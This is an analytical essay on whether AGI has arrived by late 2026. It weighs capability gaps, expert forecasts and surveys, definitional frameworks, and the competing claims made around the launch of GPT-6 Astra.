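Developers can avoid much of this by mixing old examples into the new training when they retrain a model. Doing so every day for every customer would cost far more, and the model would also learn the customers' mistakes. Occasional retraining can fix problems, but it doesn't let a model learn continuously, as a new employee does in the first month of a job.

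### Lasting memory

A model can use any text in its context but keeps none of it once the text is removed. Enlarging the context takes much more computation because a standard model compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons, and a text 100 times as long needs 10,000 times as many, or about 500 billion. Engineers can have the model skip most of the comparisons, but it may then skip one that matters. Even with large contexts, assistants lose track of details or fail to connect them across a long conversation, as Tom's Guide notes.

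The usual remedy is a harness that saves notes and searches them later. This works if the model correctly predicts, when it writes a note, what will matter later. An assistant might record that a customer prefers email but leave out a passing remark about moving house, then fail to work out why the next letter was returned.

GPT-6 Astra's higher score on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that good software for managing context helps a great deal in some settings. But a game has a clear goal and an end, so it is easier to judge which information is worth keeping in a game than over a year of office work.

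### Learning from few examples

A thirteen-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words at most. A model trained on 17 trillion tokens has processed more than 100,000 times as much language. Each training step changes the parameters only slightly, so a model usually needs many examples of a pattern to learn it. It also starts from random parameter values, whereas a child starts with an evolved brain.

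*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists data efficiency, continual learning, planning at several levels of detail, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. It says language models have made no progress on any of these problems.

That claim is too strong for data efficiency. Once trained, a model can learn an unfamiliar rule from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Current models solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles this way, and their scores on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 games rose steeply during 2026. After long training, these models learn quickly within a session, but they lose what they learned when it ends. The remaining gap is therefore largely the problem of continual learning again.

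### Reliability over long tasks

Small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but can't correct its mistakes completes only 37% of 100-step tasks correctly.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success. At 50% success, METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks can measure.

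Comparing the two figures gives a hint of how agents fail. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour of task length, so that the chance of success on a task of t hours is e^(−λt). An 80% chance at 3.1 hours makes λ about 0.072, which puts the 50% point at 9.6 hours. The measured figure is well above that, so success falls more slowly with task length than a constant rate implies, perhaps because agents notice and fix some of their mistakes. But at the same rate, 99% success extends only to tasks of about eight minutes, and a curve fitted to both of METR's figures would give even less. An employer who needs 99% reliability could therefore use this agent only for much shorter tasks than one who accepts 50%.

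Reliability improves greatly when something outside the model can catch the errors. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. It first ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A model can make countless mistakes on the way to such a proof, because the checker rejects them. (People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the right one.)

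Nobody has a checker like that for a negotiation or a staffing plan. A model can also become more capable without becoming more dependable. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he continued to use mainly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one experienced user's impression.

### Action in the physical world

A robot has to choose how hard to grip a cup and then deal with what happens. Text leaves out much of what a robot needs to know because writers assume that readers have bodies, and a video of someone pouring tea does not record the forces in the hand. The chapter on robots and other embodied systems in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), makes a point similar to Judea Pearl's, that acting lets a learner test what causes what. It does not call a body strictly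 necessary for this.

Researchers train robots over very large numbers of trials, partly in simulation, and use language models to plan their actions. Success in simulation may not carry over to the real world, because a simulator can leave out details such as a loose cable or a wet floor. According to the chapter, as of early 2025 nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but no intrinsic obstacle was in sight. The rising scores of 2026 provide little evidence about robots, because time horizons, ARC and the main tests of paid work all use digital tasks. How much this gap matters depends on whether a definition of AGI includes physical work.

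### LeCun, Marcus and Dettmers

Yann LeCun thinks predicting text is the wrong way to learn about the world. In a March 2024 podcast, he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At about 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times as much as the text used to train a large model. He wants to build systems with a world model, which predicts in abstract terms how a situation will develop and ignores details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. The system would plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Hassabis also lists world models and continual learning among the things AGI still needs.

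The byte count is a poor argument for this. What a person sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes carry no new information, and people blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun also underestimated what text contains. In January 2022 he said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could answer questions about situations like this. Their success does not refute his case for learning by acting, because a system can describe what happens when someone pushes a table even if it cannot carry one.

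Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argues that neural networks are good at cases resembling their training data and unreliable elsewhere. He would combine them with systems that follow explicit rules. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", but it has since kept improving on almost every benchmark. His criticism of its reliability has held up better, as the eight-minute calculation suggests. Even the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis partly supports his case for combining the two approaches, since it came from a neural network working with a strict symbolic checker. In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that by the end of 2027 no AI would be able to do eight of ten listed tasks, which range from following a new film to writing Pulitzer-quality books.

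Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues from physics and cost. Fletcher and Khan cite him as someone who denies that anyone will ever reach AGI. In a December 2025 essay, he pointed out that chips have to move data as well as calculate with it, that chipmakers have already used up most of the large one-off gains, such as lower precision, and that steady improvement takes exponentially more resources. He expected perhaps one or two more years of useful scaling.

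A scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 shows what he means. They found that a model's log-perplexity is roughly proportional to compute^(−0.05), so ten times the compute lowers it by only 11%. By that law, lowering it from GPT-4's 0.91 to the 0.76 that OpenAI reported for a later model would take about 37 times the compute. Lowering it by the same proportion again would take about 1,350 times the original compute.

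Developers can improve on this with better methods. The fall to 0.76 came with the ability to do new mathematics, so a small gain in prediction may matter a great deal. Dettmers's argument is convincing about brute scaling but much less convincing about AGI as a whole. He also counts physical work as part of AGI, which makes his target harder to reach than a purely cognitive one.

| Sceptical claim | State in late 2026 |
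|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: text cannot teach a model that objects move with the table | Failed |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Failed on benchmarks |
| The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, June 2025: AI is very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium Prize Problems | Failed, if the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis holds |
| Bouchard, 2025: language models have made no progress on data efficiency or generalisation | Failed for learning within a session |
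| Voss and Jovanović, 2023: language models do not go on learning after training | Stands |
| Dettmers, 2025: one or two more years of useful scaling | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Marcus, 2024: fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |

### Automated research as a way past the gaps

Others expect present methods to lead to AGI indirectly. Language models would automate programming, then AI research in general, and the automated researchers would find whatever is missing, including a way to learn continually. If so, AGI could arrive soon even if LeCun is right that language models will never amount to it, because they would have helped invent a different design that does.

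The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has worked this out in the most detail. Its main early milestone is the "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's forecasts have shifted both earlier and later over time.

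| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fully autonomous coding in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding about three to five years later than in its previous model |
| January 2026, as reported | Autonomous coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates than before |
| November 2026 | An intelligence explosion in 2027 |

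The December figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The January figures come from HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which also quotes Marcus dismissing the original scenario as fiction. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told reporters then that many forecasters had moved their dates later after seeing how uneven AI's performance was. By November the AI Futures Project had titled its update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

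The November change followed a METR report from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes how alignment researcher Paul Christiano also came to expect very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz put the chance that a system would fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought the forecasters were correcting for evidence they should have taken into account months earlier, and he warned them against treating 2027 as the baseline.

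The speedup from faster programmers depends on how much research time goes to thinking and how much to experiments. If a project spends 90% of its time waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast programmers would make it only 11% faster (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). If experiments take 10% of the time, the project could go ten times as fast. Better researchers may also need fewer experiments. Forecasts that move by several years and back within twenty months suggest that nobody knows these quantities well.

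### Surveys of researchers

In a much-quoted survey that accompanied the AAAI report, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to AIhub's *Report on the Future of AI Research* (2025), 475 researchers answered the survey, and a panel of 24 experienced researchers covered 17 topics. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of the respondents were in academia and 53% were in North America.

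TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* presents this as 76% of all 475 respondents. That may overstate the number, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, for example. Also, someone who expects present methods to work after one or two new ideas, or to automate the search for those ideas, could truthfully answer "unlikely" to the question as worded.

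In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers a similar question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said they are enough. Only 3.9% thought AGI impossible. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that a larger share in the same survey, 69.6%, said superintelligence requires a breakthrough.

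The 76% and 52.4% figures come from different samples and different questions, so the drop does not show that researchers changed their minds. The Cybernews answers are also not quite consistent. Of its respondents, 23 (22.3%) said that AGI already exists, but only 20 said that current methods are sufficient to reach it. At least three researchers therefore said that AGI exists without saying that current methods are sufficient.

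### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016, using two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans.

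| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 figures come from a survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024, invited 19,874 people, analysed 1,580 responses and published the results in September 2026. Staff of the leading companies were probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to.

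The gap between the two milestones is illogical. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outdo people at every task could fill every occupation, and the predicted date for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different respondents got each question, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce the gap. AI Impacts does not know the cause. Respondents may think of things machines already do when asked about "every task", and of priests and nursery teachers when asked about "every occupation".

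In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the later dates by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But the definition concerns only what someone could build, not what firms will adopt. Respondents may have misread it in the same way, which would explain part of the gap.

Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts for the same milestone can differ by ten to fifteen years depending on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance of reaching a milestone would be 50%, and others for the chance of reaching it by a given year.

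Forecasts on the website Metaculus also vary with the definition of AGI. In July 2026, its users estimated that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The later milestone requires a robot that can assemble a model car from a kit, so the difficulty of physical work accounts for part of the four-year difference.

In late 2023, Imagining the Digital Future asked 231 experts whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had arrived, and 45% thought it likely while 49% did not. Because researchers agree so little on a definition, someone could expect AGI by 2030 and still doubt there would be a consensus by 2040.

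The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. In April and May 2026 it asked the panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert estimate was 80%.

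If the panel agrees this century that AGI has been achieved, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. The 2050 figure, often quoted as the experts' date for AGI, leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the median 80% chance of agreement by the 50% chance that it comes by 2050 gives about a 40% chance overall, which reaches 50% around 2057. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute had earlier revised its account of another question after readers pointed out that a forecast of what panellists will say is not a probability of the event.

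### Disagreement about progress

Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), all the experts answered the same questions, but disagreement between them accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions.

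Some of that disagreement is about narrow questions that will be settled in time. In the same report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these problems, so if the proof holds, this happened fourteen years before that date.

In spring 2026 the panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median date for reaching eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3.1, and the horizon had just doubled in a single update.

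## Claims that AGI has already arrived

About a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey said AGI already exists. People have claimed this publicly since 2023, using several different criteria.

### From "sparks" to a comment in *Nature*

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. They used a definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists: a very general ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience. They tested GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, law and medicine, and called it an early and still incomplete AGI. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, critics largely accepted what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

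Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford dropped the qualification and wrote that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Because a model has to learn a good deal about the world to predict the next word, he suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do many other things. People can reason without language, since some who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. He replies that models have no clean division between language and reasoning.

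His criterion sets almost no standard of quality. It resembles the weakest of Wang's four interpretations of "general", which only requires a system to be able to try any problem.

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, made a stronger claim in a comment in *Nature*. They started from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and asked for real competence across many fields. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

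- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the best models meet the first two standards, and that hardly any human meets the third. They do not require a system to have a body, citing Stephen Hawking as an example, and they do not require independent goals, since the Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked. They also do not count slow learning against a system, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one.

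Philosophers raised objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin imagined a table listing a suitable answer to every possible typed input. It would pass any typed test without being intelligent, so he concluded that it matters how a system produces its answers. This refutes the view that intelligence is good output. It is a weaker objection to the view that good output is evidence of intelligence, because the table would be larger than the visible universe and nobody could build it. Maudlin replied that language models show an unintelligent system can be much smaller, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

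Daniel Story found that Chen and colleagues shift their definition of AGI. They define it by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to a similar slip, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Story is right about the wording, though limiting the definition to non-physical tasks would fix it. The chess example has a more serious problem. It compares two people who have finished learning, but someone who defines AGI by learning wants to know how long the next game will take to learn.

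### What Huang and Brockman said

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI" in an interview released on 22 March 2026. According to TechSpot, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him about AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to last forever. On that reading, a briefly popular product might be enough. Running a business for longer is harder. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months.

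OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman did not answer yes or no. He said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes this account from Frederic Lardinois's report for The New Stack. Brockman ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

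Some reports made this sound more definite. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites the Washington Post for the statement that Astra qualifies as AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. The two accounts are compatible if Brockman was giving his own opinion. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials.

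Brockman's reason, as Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* summarises it, is that one system now solves hard scientific problems and does ordinary office work through the same screens that people use. This describes Astra's range but doesn't give a threshold for AGI.

His colleagues had given different answers shortly before. Huxiu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there.

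On 6 September Huang posted that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Brockman replied to Huang that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, far below Astra's score with either harness.

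### Replies from researchers

Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, and called the announcement an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus published his own ten-point definition and judged that Astra met one or two of the points, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Ben Goertzel, who found no creative spark in Astra, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" on the way to greater intelligence. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than people and have read far less, yet learn and reason much better. No human meets that standard, so Bach is describing something beyond human-level AGI. Agüera y Arcas complains in the same article that many people now say "AGI" when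 they mean superintelligence.

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tested it by giving it large jobs with short instructions. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer.

| Job | What Fable produced | Where it fell short |
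|---|---|---|
| Turn a small USB keyboard into a game console | Six playable games at the first attempt, without public instructions | Mollick reports no failure |
| Launch a business earning $20,000 a year | A plan to sell news of upcoming park and water projects, based on records from 201 local governments | He stopped it before launch, doubting that it could handle sales and marketing |
| Recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 | A website with a piece on each of 35 major works | The first version was dull and the second childish, and it noticed neither fault |
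| Do original research on entrepreneurship | A study finding that registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its company filing fee from $50 to $1 | The paper ran to 182 pages, and it had not registered its plan in advance as instructed |

Mollick calls the result "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He found few simple errors and saw weaknesses mostly in taste and judgement. In the research project, the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He says he sometimes could not tell a fault in the model from a difference in taste or a vague request. He also says no human has fully checked the research, so his assessment of its quality is partly a first impression. The Auden project still shows a specific gap, because Fable could fix each problem within minutes but only after Mollick had pointed it out.

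### A framework for judging the claims

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by the business administration researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes a procedure for judging such claims. It sorts definitions into five families by what they count as achieving AGI. A sixth, deflationary position holds that no single definition is available or even desirable.

Aguilera Briones rates each family as low, partial or high on five criteria, using one example from each family. The criteria are whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it specifies if a system must set its own goals, whether it includes a precise standard of comparison, and whether its results stay comparable over time.

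| Family and example | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Precise standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: beats humans at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic: OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels: Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human cognitive profile: Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
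| Learning efficiency: Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

There is no total score because it would hide the differences. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. A financial interest is a reason to want an independent examiner, though it does not make a definition wrong.

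Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the performance family of definitions could support the claim. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare systems with a well-educated adult, but they require a match in all ten domains, which GPT-5 did not achieve. Outperforming that adult on many tasks is a much easier standard, even though both standards are described in similar terms.

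This finding is useful, but the ratings are less secure. Aguilera Briones chose and scored all the examples alone, and nobody has tested whether other raters would agree. The performance family rates poorly partly because its example is a reconstruction that lists no tasks. A performance definition that fixed its tasks and comparison group in advance would do much better. The criteria suit definitions meant to settle public disputes. Someone who wanted an early warning of danger might accept a vaguer definition and some false alarms.

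The audit is easy to apply to the September statements. Brockman judged his own company's product, Huang judged a product trained on his company's chips, and neither named an outside examiner.

### Five definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Business Standard lists three results closer to office work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 59.3% on the office tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. The launch tables did not include a GDPval score.

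| Definition | Threshold | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | None set; matching people on ARC-AGI-3 can stand in for one | 62.7% with the standard harness, 99.9% with OpenAI's features | Efficiency not measured; the stand-in is met with one harness only |
| Human cognitive profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100% across ten domains | Project scores cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5 as of August 2026 | Not measured |
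| Economic value (OpenAI's Charter) | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | 41.4% to 72.6% on three tests of computer work | Not measured |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Level 2: at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Very high scores in some fields, but no agreed set of tasks | Level 1 met; level 2 not measured |
| Open-ended language ability (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Can do things nobody directly trained it to do | Worked out the rules of unfamiliar games | Met, as it was by the models of 2023 |

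Astra clearly meets only the last definition, but it doesn't clearly fail any of the others. Huang's announcement and Marcus's statement that Astra falls short "by conventional definitions" are both stronger claims than these measurements support.

Astra would probably fail the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, because a tenth of the points are for lasting memory. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, Astra invented its own shorthand for tracking a game and planning moves, but lost it when the game ended, according to Huxiu. Within a game, however, it learned efficiently. In the run with OpenAI's features, it needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

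The economic row is harder to guess because the three percentages are shares of tasks or points, not comparisons with people doing the same work. A score of 41.4% could be above or below what an office worker would get.

### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

If testers filled in every blank in the table, they would settle some of the disputes. They would know whether Astra remembers last week's instructions, how it compares with a median accountant, and what share of paid work it does better than people. An independent team could also check Mollick's research paper. Marcus's count of one or two points out of ten is also a factual claim, once the items on his list are settled.

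Other disputes would continue. Agüera y Arcas and Bach can agree on how much text a model was trained on and what it can do afterwards, but still differ on whether AGI must learn from less. Story and Chen's group differ on whether bodily skills count, and no score for Astra would decide that. Everyone accepts both ARC-AGI-3 results, but not everyone counts OpenAI's memory features as part of the system.

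Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark could be of either kind. It becomes a question of fact if he says beforehand what Astra would have to produce to change his mind.

Huxiu draws a different conclusion from the disagreement. It argues that AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would have ended if a system had really crossed the threshold. But people who use different thresholds would still disagree, as they could about Clerk, the invented office system, so the continuing dispute is evidence that the definitions differ and very little evidence about Astra.

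### Two ways to move the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived accuse doubters of raising the standard after every success. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this habit in 2004, and a well-known quip is that AI is whatever machines haven't done yet. Playing chess, reading printed text and recognising speech once seemed to need intelligence, but many people reclassified them as mere computation after machines could do them. Chen's group also complains that critics demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries from machines but not from individual people.

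Critics are sometimes justified in demanding a harder test after a machine passes one. People took chess as a sign of general ability because humans who play it well can usually do many other things. Deep Blue could not, so its victory showed that chess was a poor test for machines. But a critic who drops a test only because a machine passed it makes the claim "this is not AGI" impossible to refute.

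The ARC puzzles fall between these cases. Their designers made each version harder than the last, but published the changes and applied them only to later results. Aguilera Briones still rates the series only partly stable, because scores on successive versions cannot be compared directly. Huxiu adds that the ARC Prize Foundation had expected AI to remain clumsy and wasteful even when it solved unfamiliar games, and that Astra's results contradicted this.

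The opposite accusation is that companies lower the bar when they have something to announce. OpenAI's wording plainly shows a lower standard, since its Charter compares systems with people at work, while Brockman spoke of a feeling and a spiritual concept. Gizmodo suggests that Altman found the term AGI unhelpful when OpenAI needed to play down its competitors' progress, and useful again for promoting Astra. This motive is hard to prove, and Altman had expressed doubts about the term as early as 2024.

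Huang's two statements contradict each other, because AGI could not have arrived with Astra in September if it had already been achieved by March. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out his commercial interest, but the statements would be contradictory even without it.

Some undemanding definitions of AGI predate the models they are now applied to. Agüera y Arcas has used much the same criterion since 2023, when models were far weaker, so he did not adopt it to suit Astra. Mollick chose his definition after using Fable 5.2 for some time. It leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, and even by that easier standard he said only "almost".
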